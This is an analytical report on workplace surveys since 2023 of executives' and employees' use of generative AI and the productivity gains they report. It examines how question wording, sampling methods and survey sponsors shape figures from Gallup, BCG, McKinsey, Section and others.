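# Executive and employee views of generative AI productivity gains: what workplace surveys since 2023 show

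## What the surveys ask, and whom they ask

Generative AI is software such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Claude that produces text, code or images on request. Since 2023, consultancies, software companies, polling firms and central banks have asked workers and executives how much they use it on the job and what they gain from it. In most surveys that question both groups, leaders (senior people who direct managers or whole firms) report more use and larger gains than their staff.

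A survey of 5,000 white-collar workers by Section, a firm that sells AI training, made that difference widely known when the Wall Street Journal reported on it in January 2026. More than 40% of executives said AI saved them more than eight hours a week, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. Two-thirds of non-managers said it saved them less than two hours or no time at all, according to Slashdot's *CEOs Say AI is Making Work More Efficient*. Similar headlines have followed. In December 2026, *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reported that most ordinary workers disagreed with their bosses on that point.

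At face value, many executives have gained a full eight-hour working day each week, and most of their staff have gained almost nothing. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what people meant by a gain and who answered.

### Four things called a productivity gain

The most concrete of the four is time saved, meaning the extra hours a person says the same work would have taken without AI. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) describes an unusually careful version of the question. The survey reminded respondents how many hours they had worked the previous week, then asked how many more they would have needed to do the same work without generative AI. In November 2024, people who had used generative AI that week reported saving an average of 5.4% of their working hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Even so, respondents have to guess how long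 the work would have taken. The order of the questions also matters, and the economists who ran the survey later revised their 2024 results because they had changed that order.

Employees' ratings of AI's effect on their own work have no unit, such as hours saved. In Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a running survey of the US workforce, 65% of employees whose organisation had, to their knowledge, implemented AI said in May 2026 that it had had a positive effect on their productivity and efficiency. That 65% can include both someone who saves ten minutes a week and someone who saves ten hours. About half of US employees (49%) said in August 2026 that their organisation had implemented AI, so the 65% represents roughly a third of the workforce. On a separate question, only 14% of the same group strongly agreed that AI had transformed how their organisation gets work done.

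Surveys can also ask about a firm's labour productivity, or output per worker, which few employees can see. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected "the volume of sales per employee" over the past three years. About 89% reported no effect. Their question covered all types of AI, including machine learning and robots, whereas the St. Louis economists asked only about generative AI.

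The same executives also predicted an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years. This is an expectation, the fourth kind of figure called a productivity gain, and a careless headline can easily present it as a gain already achieved.

People in the same company can give very different answers about AI's effects without anyone lying or making a mistake. Suppose an insurance office has 200 employees and sales of £20 million a year, or £100,000 per employee. A claims clerk drafts letters with a chatbot and reckons it saves her two hours a week. Asked to rate its effect on her work, she picks "extremely positive", because she hated writing those letters. The finance director checks the accounts and reports no effect on sales per employee, because staff numbers and sales haven't changed. Asked about the next three years, the director predicts a gain of about 3%, since the firm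 plans to let six people leave without replacing them, and £20 million divided among 194 people is roughly £103,000 each. A journalist could write four different stories from these answers, at least one of them featuring a gap between executives and staff.

Loran (2026), in *80% of employees feel more productive from AI*, contrasts that 80% with the 37% of companies that see the gain in profit. The first figure measures how employees feel, while the second measures companies' financial results. Profit also depends on prices, wages and the cost of the software, so the two figures could both be right without contradiction.

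### From hours saved to output per hour

Time saved and labour productivity are connected by a little arithmetic. Suppose a week's work would take *H* hours without AI, and AI removes a share *s* of them. The same output now takes *H*(1 − *s*) hours. Output per hour is therefore 1/(1 − *s*) times what it was, and the increase is

1/(1 − *s*) − 1 = *s*/(1 − *s*).

Two hours saved in a 40-hour week is 5% of hours, which gives 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, more output per hour. Eight hours saved is 20% of hours, which gives 0.20/0.80, or 25%, more output per hour. The conversion hardly changes the percentage for small savings, but raises it by a quarter for savings of the size that many executives reported to Section.

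The 40 hours in that calculation are the hours the work would have taken without AI. The St. Louis economists instead divide the hours saved by the hours people actually worked with AI, which directly gives the gain in output per hour. Someone who worked 40 hours and would have needed two more without AI did 42 hours' worth of work, a gain of 5%. Saving eight hours is a 20% gain in output per hour if the person worked 40 hours with AI, and a 25% gain if the work would have taken 40 hours without it. A survey that asks only how many hours AI saves each week doesn't establish which of these two weeks the respondent had in mind.

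An employer sees the gain from saved time only if that time goes into work as productive as the rest. If a clerk spends two saved hours on longer breaks, or on polishing letters that were already good enough, the firm pays for the same 40 hours and gets the same output. If the firm sends her home two hours early and stops paying for those hours, output per hour rises, but sales per employee, the measure Yotzov and colleagues asked about, does not change.

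The St. Louis economists note that people who finish sooner without their employer's knowledge may take the saved time as leisure on the job, which benefits them but doesn't raise measured productivity. They estimate that generative AI saves its users 5.4% of their work hours, or 1.4% of hours across all workers. Using hours, wages and time savings in a standard model of aggregate production, they estimate a 1.1% rise in productivity, which they describe as a potential gain that official statistics may not show for some time.

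### How people come to be in the sample

Even on the simpler question of how many firms use AI at all, results can vary widely with the choice of respondents and wording. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025, while the figure in the US Census Bureau's business survey that December was 18%. Yotzov and colleagues, who cite both, found 69% in their own survey of executives. They attribute the spread to differences in timing, question wording, the mix of firms and respondents' incentives. Results from a single survey are not always comparable over time either. Gowder, summarising a Federal Reserve note on AI adoption, mentions that the Census series changed its method in late 2025.

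Most employee surveys use either a probability panel or an opt-in panel. To build a probability panel, a pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as all postal addresses, and invites them to answer surveys online. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling. An opt-in panel is much cheaper and is made up of volunteers, who often join after seeing an advertisement or a website that offers rewards for answering questionnaires. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three samples of each kind in 2021, with nearly 30,000 US adults in total, against 28 benchmarks from high-quality government sources. The probability panels missed by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8.

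Much of the opt-in error seems to have come from what Pew calls "bogus respondents", who make little or no effort to answer truthfully and usually say yes. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least ten of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1 to 2% in the probability panels. Such respondents could inflate the results of a survey about AI, where "yes" usually means that the respondent uses it or benefits from it.

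Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random recruitment no longer guarantees an accurate survey. They work for Verasight, which sells both probability and opt-in samples. Pew's own test partly supports them, since all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, while two of the opt-in samples came within one point. Still, the probability panels were clearly more accurate overall across 28 measures, and the opt-in samples' average error of 5.8 points is far too small to account for a gap like the one Section found.

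Executives are harder to survey reliably because there are so few of them. If a paid online panel of 1,000 people includes 20 executives, and 2% of the other 980 (about 20 people) claim to be executives to qualify for the fee, about half of the "executives" in the results will be impostors. Yotzov and colleagues cite earlier research in which impostors made up as much as 80% of respondents in paid surveys of narrow groups.

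Some surveys reach executives through institutions they already deal with. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank each run a standing panel of senior managers, and Macquarie University runs a similar one in Australia. The American and British panels recruit by telephone, which lets staff confirm each person's position and company, and they don't pay members. Executives take part to share their views, see the results and stay on good terms with the central bank. Sales and employment growth reported by the American and British members has tracked the national figures for years, and their forecasts for their own firms have agreed well with what happened a year later. These panels don't capture employees' views. One person answers for the whole firm, usually a chief executive or someone senior in finance, who may know the sales figures precisely but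 have little idea how a claims clerk uses a chatbot.

Some surveys use a weaker sort of sample, made up of people who are easy to reach. INFORMS's *The AI Divide at Work* (2026), an article on how employers and employees see AI, draws partly on a questionnaire sent to alumni, students and corporate contacts of a university in Budapest. The questionnaire may be useful for deciding what to ask next, but its percentages describe only the group that received it.

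### What a margin of error leaves out

A survey's margin of error measures only the chance variation that comes from picking people at random. For 5,000 people and a share near 50%, it is about 1.4 percentage points either way. If 250 of them are executives, the margin for executives alone is about six points, but many surveys that compare job levels report only the margin for the full sample. Neither margin accounts for people who declined to take part, misread the question, misremembered their week or claimed a job they do not have.

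Opt-in samples are not drawn at random, so the usual margin-of-error calculation does not apply to them. Langer (2026), a pollster, pointed out at a conference of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) in May that the association itself calls such margins "misleading". Under AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), researchers who use non-probability samples may report a measure of precision only if they describe in detail the statistical model behind it. Otherwise they must say that they are not providing one.

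A large sample does not help much either. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of 38,375 people, all recruited online without random selection. A random sample of that size would have a chance error of about half a percentage point. The accuracy of this one depends on whether quotas and weights for characteristics such as age, sex and education have made the volunteers resemble everyone else. The US government research office OPRE (2024) warns that such weights need strong assumptions, because nobody knows how likely any given person was to volunteer. People who answer surveys on a computer for rewards may plausibly also be likelier than average to have tried a chatbot, and weighting by age and education would not remove that difference.

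Lazer and colleagues state clearly which group each percentage describes, which many survey sponsors do not. They report that 33% of all workers use AI at least monthly and say it saves them an hour or more a week. Since 45% of workers use AI at least monthly, the same finding could be reported as nearly three-quarters of these users saving that much time. Both figures are correct, but a company with something to sell would probably publish the higher one.

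### Who pays for the survey

Many of the best-known surveys come from companies with something to sell. Section's web page for *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026) tells leaders to benchmark their staff's AI skills regularly and advertises a product that does this. The software company Asana surveyed 1,000 Australian leaders and office workers, and Lagonsin (2026), in *Australian executives & workers split on AI progress*, reports that on a 100-point scale for "AI execution", workers scored their own organisations at 58.2 on average and executives scored theirs at 75.2. The score doesn't measure any of the four gains described above. The consulting firm BCG (2026), which sells strategy advice, surveyed nearly 12,000 people and concluded that "strategic clarity" is the driving force of long-term success with AI.

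Sponsor bias does not always favour large gains. A company that sells AI software benefits from a finding that AI saves everyone hours. A company that sells training benefits from a finding that executives are delighted and their staff are struggling, because it offers to fix that problem. Section's result would suit a training company. It may still be right, since surveys from sponsors with different products have also found leaders more positive than staff. But a sponsor decides which questions to ask, whom to count in the base and which percentages to put in the press release, and it can make all those choices in its own favour without falsifying any answers.

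A well-sampled survey can also have a sponsor with an interest in the results. Gallup has a properly recruited panel, but it sells workplace advice, and the headline finding on its AI page is that managers' support drives adoption. AAPOR's code requires researchers to disclose the sponsor, the original source of the money and the exact wording of each question. The wording is often the most useful of these because it shows which kind of gain respondents were asked about.

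## How many employees use chatbots at work, and what leaders believe about it

About a third of US employees used AI at work several times a week in August 2026, up from roughly one in nine in 2023, according to Gallup's surveys of large random samples of employees. Other surveys published in 2026 put workplace use anywhere from a fifth to more than nine-tenths. Much of that range exists because the surveys cover different groups of people, or count firms instead of people.

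### Use since 2023

Gallup asks full- and part-time employees of US organisations, aged 18 and over, how often they use AI in their role. It counts anyone who answers "a few times a year" or more often as a user. The question covers all kinds of AI, so a warehouse planner who uses a forecasting program but has never used a chatbot can count as a user. Gallup calls use a few times a week or more "frequent", and BCG calls it "regular".

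Gallup surveyed 22,368 employees in late 2025 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Employee-leader AI use gap persists*) and 23,717 in February 2026 (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). With samples this large, chance alone can shift a result by about 0.6 percentage points either way, and somewhat more after weighting. A rise of three points in a quarter is therefore almost certainly real, but a rise of one point may not be.

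| Gallup survey | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 21% | 11% | – |
| Mid-2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| October–November 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| May 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

The figures up to mid-2025 are from Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*, which also puts daily use at 4% in mid-2024. Daily use has quadrupled in a little over two years. The share of employees who use AI is growing more slowly than before, rising five points in the summer of 2025 but one point between May and August 2026. Existing users are using it more often, with about a fifth using it daily in mid-2025 and about three in ten by August 2026. Kemp, in *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*, reports that 49%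 of employees never used AI in their role in late 2025.

Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that more than six in ten AI users surveyed by Gallup named chatbots or virtual assistants among the types of tool they use. Writing and editing tools were named by 36% and coding assistants by 14% (people could name several). At the time, 40% to 45% of employees used AI, so roughly a quarter of the workforce used a chatbot for work at least occasionally. The share using generative AI was higher, because many writing tools and coding assistants are also generative AI.

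The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask about generative AI directly in their Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey designed to represent US adults aged 18 to 64. The survey also supplied the St. Louis Fed's estimates of time saved. According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note that compares several surveys, between 5,000 and 6,000 people have typically answered the generative AI questions each quarter since August 2024. They read a short definition, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and then answer "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Further questions cover the previous week.

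The share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the previous week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The share who use it for their job at all rose from 40.7% to 45.2% in the six months to May 2026, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*.

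Gallup and the economists both surveyed workers in November 2025. Gallup found that 12% of employees used AI daily, and the economists found that 12% of workers had used generative AI daily in the previous week. The other figures differ as expected from their questions. Gallup had more users overall (46% against 41%) because it counts all AI and includes people who use it only a few times a year. The economists had more weekly users (35% against 26%) because they counted anyone who had used it once in the previous week, while Gallup required a few uses. The two teams used separate samples and got the same daily figure, which is good reason to trust it.

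Neither series shows much about how heavily people use the software, but the economists also report that generative AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in 2024. Since 39.2% of workers had used it that week, the average user had its help for about 16% of their hours, or between six and seven hours in a 40-hour week, assuming users work about as many hours as everyone else.

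Two other recent figures appear to conflict with these. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, cites a study by Gallup and two partners in which 28% of US employees use AI at least weekly. That is lower than Gallup's own 32% in August for a stricter threshold, but the study ran for two years, so many of its answers may be older. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos found that the share of US adults who use AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Gallup's daily figure rose only from 13% to 16% between February and August. But Edelman's figure covers all adults and any purpose, and a person with a five-day job who uses AI six days a week is also using it at home.

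### Why published rates differ so much

The share of firms that use AI can differ widely from the share of workers who use it, even when everyone answers accurately. A hypothetical town has nine shops of five people each and one insurer with 455 staff. Only the insurer uses AI, and a third of its staff use it each week. Then 10% of the town's firms use AI, 91% of its workers have an employer that uses AI, and 30% of its workers use AI themselves.

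The US economy follows the same pattern as this town, but less extremely. Allen notes that 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, and that these firms employ only 27% of workers. The 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employees employ 56%.

The Census Bureau surveys 1.2 million businesses in rotation and gets about 20,000 responses every two weeks to a questionnaire that asks, among other things, whether the business used AI in the last two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a rate of 19.8% for the period ending on 3 May 2026, with 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and under 20% among those with four or fewer. The rates seem to have changed little over the summer, since *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*, which charts the same survey to 9 August, shows roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the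 largest using AI.

A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that weighting firms by their number of employees raised the Bureau's figure for the end of 2025 from 18% to 32%.

Even so, 32% is far below the share that executives reported to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta in November 2025. According to its panel of senior managers, 78% of workers were at firms that used AI, and 54% were at firms that used large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. All three figures are weighted by employment, so weighting cannot explain the difference. The Atlanta Fed shows executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and machine learning for data processing, and an executive who would answer no to a general question about AI may well recognise something on the list. The Census Bureau asks whoever fills in the form, and Allen reports that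 10% to 11% say they do not know. Allen also suggests that the Census form may still lead people to think only of substantial uses, and that senior leaders may feel some pressure to report AI use.

The Census figure seems to understate how many workers use AI. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, more than the 32% whose employers used any AI by the Census measure. Some of those workers are self-employed or work for governments, two groups the Census survey leaves out. Many of the rest must be using chatbots at firms that reported no AI use, either because the use was too slight to mention or because the office that filled in the form didn't know about it.

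Small changes in a survey question's wording can greatly change the measured rate of AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses about using AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", which includes work such as a manufacturer's accounting. Measured use rose by 7.5 points in manufacturing, from about 5% to about 12%, and by 10.6 points in professional services. The increase in professional services was much smaller in proportion, presumably because a consultant who drafts a report with AI was already using it to produce a service.

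Gallup had a similar experience when it asked employees whether their organisation had implemented AI. In May 2025, employees could answer only yes or no, and 44% said yes. In August 2025, Gallup added "don't know", which 23% chose, and the yes share fell to 37%. Kemp warns that the two results are not comparable, so the drop does not show that companies had given up on AI that summer.

Allen cites a survey by Hartley and colleagues in which 33% of workers who used generative AI did so every day in December 2025. This nearly agrees with the economists' survey, in which daily users were 12% of all workers, or about 30% of the 41% who used generative AI for their job.

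Employees' use varies most by type of job. In late 2025, 40% of employees whose work could reasonably be done from home were regular users, against 17% of other employees, according to Kemp. In August 2026, daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries that Gallup tracks. Many consultancies and software firms survey only office workers, so they will find far more use than surveys of the whole workforce.

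A worker's job only partly explains whether they use generative AI, though. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that at least one in five workers used it in 80% of occupations, but in most of these occupations fewer than half did. Measures of how well a job suits the technology explained only about half of the variation in use between workers. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found large gaps in use between the United States and Europe and among European countries, and traced an important share of them to differences in each country's workers and firms. They also found that use was higher where firms actively encouraged it.

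### Use by rank

Gallup and BCG have both tracked AI use by rank since 2023. Both find that leaders use AI more than the people below them, but the gap has grown in Gallup's surveys and shrunk in BCG's.

| Regular use (at least a few times a week) | Leaders | Managers | Individual contributors | Gap between leaders and individual contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2023 | 17% | 15% | 9% | 8 points |
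| Gallup, late 2025 | 44% | 30% | 23% | 21 points |
| Gallup, second quarter of 2026 | 51% | 36% | 26% | 25 points |
| BCG, 2023 | 80% | 46% | 20% | 60 points |
| BCG, 2024 | 88% | 64% | 52% | 36 points |
| BCG, 2025 | 85% | 78% | 51% | 34 points |
| BCG, 2026 | 93% | 88% | 74% | 19 points |

Gallup's latest figures by rank are in *AI and Workplace Productivity*, which defines leaders as managers of managers and includes every kind of employer. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) covers 11,749 people in 14 countries and regions, all at organisations with revenue of at least $100 million. About a third are leaders, a third managers and a third "frontline employees", BCG's term for white-collar staff who manage nobody. Gallup uses "front-line" in the more usual sense, for people such as production workers, and found that 9% of them were regular users in 2025. BCG's figure for the same year was 51%, but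 the two aren't comparable because they cover different kinds of workers.

The gap between leaders and staff widened in Gallup's surveys and narrowed in BCG's partly for arithmetic reasons. Gallup's leaders have consistently been about twice as likely as individual contributors to be regular users, at 17% versus 9% initially and 51% versus 26% later. Both shares roughly tripled, so the gap between them did too. BCG's leaders started at 80%, so they could gain at most 20 points, while their staff started at 20% and could gain 80.

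New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few non-users remain. If leaders are just further along that curve than their staff, the gap in use between them will grow for a while and then close. The employees Gallup surveyed would be on the early part of the curve and those BCG surveyed on the late part. If this fully explains the gap, it should begin to close in Gallup's surveys once most leaders are regular users.

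The gap between ranks may not close completely, because Gallup's individual contributors include nurses, cashiers and machine operators, many of whom have little to gain from a chatbot. Between 2023 and late 2025, regular use rose from 13% to 40% in jobs that could be done remotely, and from 8% to 17% in other jobs. Kemp notes that leaders are more likely to hold office jobs, and that this probably explains part of the gap. BCG surveys only white-collar workers, so its individual contributors do work more like their bosses' work.

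The surveys' levels of use are harder to reconcile than their trends. In the United States, 62% of BCG's frontline employees were regular users in 2026, against 26% of Gallup's individual contributors. Limiting Gallup's sample to office jobs would close part of the gap, since 40% of people in remote-capable jobs, including managers and leaders, were regular users a few months earlier. Accounting for company size would probably close more of it, because large firms use more AI. The remaining difference of perhaps 10 or 15 points may come from how BCG recruited its respondents. Its slides describe their age, industry and rank but not the recruitment method.

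The 2023 figures are odder still, with 80% of leaders using AI regularly in BCG's survey and 17% in Gallup's. Among Gallup's employees in remote-capable jobs, the figure was 13%. Differences in industry and company size can't plausibly explain the gap between 17% and 80%, so BCG's leaders that year must have been unusually keen or understood the question differently. Gallup is a much better guide to the level of use across the workforce. BCG is more useful for the direction of change among white-collar staff at large companies, but even there the trend is uneven. Frontline use did not grow between 2024 and 2025, then rose by 23 points in a year. BCG's frontline use ranges from 62% in the United States, France and Italy to 95% in India, so a change in the mix of markets between editions could explain some of that jump. But use among Gallup's individual contributors also grew faster, from 16%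 in mid-2025 to 26% a year later, so much of the jump is probably real.

In BCG's survey, 84% of respondents (9,923 of 11,749) are regular users, but a third of the respondents are leaders, and no company has that large a share of leaders. In a firm with 5% leaders, 15% managers and 80% other white-collar staff, BCG's rates for each group would give 77%. The same problem affects any total that BCG reports for all respondents, including its figures on time saved.

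### What leaders think their staff do

McKinsey surveyed 118 executives and 3,002 employees in the United States in October and November 2024. *Leaders underestimate employees’ AI use* reports that executives estimated only 4% of employees used generative AI for at least 30% of their daily work, whereas 13% of employees said they did.

The chart underneath instead breaks down the executives' answers by when they expect employees to use generative AI for more than 30% of their daily tasks: 4% said employees already do, 16% said within a year, 56% in one to five years, 11% later than that, 10% never, and 3% were unsure. Because these shares add up to 100%, the 4% appears to be the share of executives who think employees already work this way, about five of the 118, and not their estimate of how many employees do. The image description in McKinsey's full report, *Superagency in the workplace*,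 also describes the figure this way, although the main text repeats the headline version.

McKinsey's comparison can't show whether executives underestimate employees' use of generative AI, because the executives are judging employees in general and each employee is judging only himself or herself. If an executive knows that 130 of her 1,000 staff already use generative AI for a third of their work, and a pollster asks when employees will be doing this, she would sensibly pick a future date because the other 870 don't do it yet. If all 118 executives were as well informed, none would answer "already", and the comparison would make them look completely out of touch.

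The employees' 13% also looks too high for the workforce as a whole. Anyone who uses generative AI for 30% of their daily tasks must use it daily, and Gallup found that only 4% of employees used AI daily in mid-2024 and 8% a year later. The employees McKinsey surveyed were evidently more familiar with the technology than most, or more generous in estimating how much of their work involved it. An executive who had guessed 4% for the whole American workforce would have been about right.

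McKinsey also asked both groups about the coming year. Among employees, 47% either already used generative AI for more than 30% of their tasks or expected to within a year, while 20% of executives thought employees would reach that level within a year. By November 2025, the Real-Time Population Survey found that 12% of workers used it daily, for any share of their tasks. Even if McKinsey's employees were twice as likely as the average worker to use it daily, their forecast was much too high. The 77% of executives who expected the change to take more than a year, or never to happen, now look more accurate than the report suggested.

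In March 2026 the training company Multiverse published the opposite finding about Britain's white-collar workforce. Its *New research reveals a critical C-suite blind spot on AI transformation* (2026) reports that 59% of leaders believe their employees "collaborate with AI every day", while 42% of employees say they do. It also found that 23% of chief executives thought employees were already handing entire tasks to AI, compared with 8% of employees who said they were. For data analysis, ITPro's *Most executives have no idea how many employees are actually using AI* gives figures of 58% for leaders and 36% for workers. It reports the difference as 25 points, but these figures are 22 points apart.

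Like McKinsey's, this comparison sets the share of leaders who hold a belief against the share of employees who have a habit. If exactly 42% of the staff at every British company used AI daily and every leader knew it, all the leaders might still say yes when asked whether employees use AI every day, since many do. They might also all say no, since most don't. The result could be 100% or 0% without any leader being mistaken. Petri's *Executives Overestimate How Much Employees Use AI at Work* describes the question as whether AI is "part of employees' daily work", and a leader could reasonably agree with that because of daily use in a single department.

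Multiverse's announcement gives no sample size. The Executive Magazine's *Identifying untapped AI potential in business leadership* reports that Multiverse surveyed 810 technology leaders and 1,190 employees in Britain and the United States. But technews3050's *The AI Maturity Gap* (2024) gives the same numbers for a survey that Multiverse published in September 2024. The magazine may have copied the wrong sample, or Multiverse may have reused the earlier data, in which case the 2026 findings would describe 2024. Two separate surveys are unlikely to have had identical samples unless Multiverse set those numbers as quotas.

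The 42% figure for employees is also odd, because Multiverse reports daily use of 48% among middle managers and 20% among individual contributors. If its employees were all in those two groups, nearly four in five would have to be middle managers to average 42%. The sample may include other ranks, but the figure can hardly describe ordinary staff. The 20% is much closer to Gallup's finding of 19% daily use among US employees in remote-capable jobs in late 2025.

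The McKinsey and Multiverse surveys don't show that leaders went from underestimating their staff's use of AI in 2024 to overestimating it by 2026. McKinsey asked about using generative AI for more than 30% of daily tasks, which few people did, while Multiverse asked about any daily use of AI, which is far more common. The surveys also covered different countries and employees of different ranks. Neither measured how far leaders' estimates were from actual use, so neither shows whether leaders guessed too high or too low.

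Leaders' estimates could plausibly be too high or too low. Some employees use AI for work without telling their employer, which would make a leader's estimate too low. Employees, in turn, don't always know what their employer is doing with AI. According to Kemp, 26% of individual contributors in August 2025 did not know whether their organisation had implemented AI, compared with 16% of managers and 7% of leaders. Leaders also can't tell who uses AI from job titles, because Bick and colleagues found that use varies widely among people who do similar work.

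A better question would ask leaders how many of every 100 people in their company used a chatbot for work last week. The pollster would then ask staff at the same companies whether they had. Leaders' answers would still depend on which employees they had in mind. In Multiverse's figures, 48% of middle managers use chatbots daily, compared with 20% of the people they manage, so a chief executive thinking of the managers she meets every day would give a much higher number than one thinking of the people under them.

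## How much time leaders and employees say they save

Surveys that compare leaders with their staff consistently find that leaders report saving more time with AI, as expected given that they use it more often. The size of the difference varies enormously. In Section's survey, executives were nearly ten times as likely as non-managers to report saving more than 12 hours a week. In the economists' Real-Time Population Survey, US managers save about 1.7 times as large a share of their hours as the average worker, who saves less than an hour a week.

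### Expectations and complaints in 2024

Upwork, a freelancing marketplace, commissioned one of the early surveys of both executives and employees. Between 16 April and 5 May 2024, 2,500 people in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada completed it: 1,250 executives, 625 full-time salaried employees and 625 freelancers. *From Burnout to Balance* (Monahan and Burlacu, 2024) reports that 96% of the executives expected AI tools to raise their company's overall productivity, while 77% of the employees who used AI said it had decreased their productivity and added to their workload "in at least one way".

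These two figures are compatible because the executives were predicting what AI would do for their companies, while the employees were describing what had already happened to them. An employee also needed only one complaint to count towards the 77%, such as spending more time reviewing AI-generated content (39%), investing time in learning the tools (23%) or getting more work to do (21%). Someone who saves five hours a week with a chatbot and spends 20 minutes checking its drafts belongs in the 77%, even though AI has made her more productive. The report's executive summary leaves out "in at least one way", which makes the finding sound far worse than it is.

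The share of people who tick at least one item also rises with the number of items a question lists. If a survey lists ten drawbacks and each applies independently to 15% of people, about 80% will tick at least one (1 − 0.85¹⁰). The same is true of a list of benefits. Asana's Australian survey asked about ten business outcomes, and Lagonsin reports that 91% of respondents saw a measurable improvement from AI in at least one. The average respondent saw improvements in only 3.1.

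The fairest comparison in Upwork's survey is between the 96% of executives who expected AI to increase productivity and the 65% of employees who believed it could. The gap of 31 points is large, although most people in both groups were optimistic. It may understate the difference, since expecting a gain is a stronger claim than believing one is possible.

Upwork also asked leaders whether workforce productivity had risen over the previous year. At companies that had deployed AI, 81% said it had, compared with 42% at companies that had not. This doesn't show that AI caused the rise, because companies that were already doing well may have been quicker to buy it.

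A British poll from the same summer, commissioned by the software company Workday, surveyed 500 business leaders and 700 workers at large organisations about the time they expected AI to save them. *Bosses and employees have wildly different expectations* (Hogg, 2024) reports that leaders thought AI could save them 4.4 hours a day each, about 50% more than workers expected for themselves. Both groups expected to save more time than most executives later reported saving. The leaders' estimate amounts to 22 hours a week, but in Section's survey, a little over a year later, only 19% of executives reported saving at least 12.

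### Section's survey of 5,000 office workers

Section surveyed 5,000 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) at firms with at least 1,000 employees in the United States, Britain and Canada. EMARKETER's *Most employees using AI are saving less than half a workday* reports that the survey ran from 26 September to 3 November 2025.

Section's own summary gives the hours saved only for the whole sample. The figures by rank come from the Wall Street Journal, and other articles repeat parts of them. Landymore's *Workers Say AI Is Useless* gives the shares at the two ends of the scale. *The AI Efficiency Puzzle* gives the shares of executives who save more than four and more than eight hours. Creative Collaboration's *Does AI save time?* (2026) adds that 33% of executives save four to eight hours and that 27% of non-managers save less than two. These figures are consistent, since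 the 33% and the "more than 40%" who save over eight hours add up to the "nearly 80%" of executives who save at least four.

| Time saved per week | Everyone surveyed | Executives | Non-managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 2% | 40% |
| More than 2 hours | 55% | – | about 33% |
| More than 4 hours | 32% | nearly 80% | – |
| More than 8 hours | 14% | more than 40% | – |
| More than 12 hours | 6% | 19% | 2% |

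Executives report saving nearly eight hours a week on average and non-managers about two, if each person is counted at the middle of their bracket and those in the top bracket at 14 hours. These averages are rough because the brackets are wide and some of the shares of respondents are approximate.

The most quoted of these numbers is the 40% of non-managers who say they save no time. Its meaning depends on whether Section also asked people who don't use AI, since they can't save time with it. Section calls the 24% a share of "the workforce", which suggests that it included them, but EMARKETER charts the same answers and labels the base as AI-using employees.

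Judging by its other results, Section probably counted the non-users, although its published findings don't settle the matter. A quarter of its respondents said they never use AI for work (26% according to Section's *85% of workers don't use AI for business value*), and 24% said they save no time. Among executives, both figures are 2%. It would be quite a coincidence for the percentages to match so closely both times if Section had left out non-users. The match implies that nearly every user saves some time, which seems implausibly high, but someone who occasionally saves ten minutes could reasonably have picked the survey's "less than 2 hours" answer.

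If so, the 40% needs correcting before it can describe how AI works for people who use it. Let *z* be the share of non-managers who save nothing and *n* the share who never use AI, and assume that every non-user answered "none". Then the share of users who save nothing is

(*z* − *n*)/(1 − *n*).

Section's summary doesn't give *n* for non-managers, so these figures are only illustrative. If 30% of non-managers never use AI, the share of users who save nothing is (0.40 − 0.30)/0.70, or 14%. If 25% never use it, the share is 20%. It can hardly be higher than that, because 25% of the whole sample never use AI, and non-managers are presumably less likely than their bosses to use it. If EMARKETER is right that the 40% already excludes non-users, the share of all non-managers who save nothing is higher than 40%. With 30% non-users, it would be 58%.

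Excluding non-users makes much less difference to the share reporting the largest savings. If 30% of non-managers don't use AI, the 2% who report saving more than 12 hours become 3% of users. The executive figure stays at 19%, because almost all executives use AI. So non-users could account for most of the non-managers who save nothing, but not for executives being so much more likely to report very large savings.

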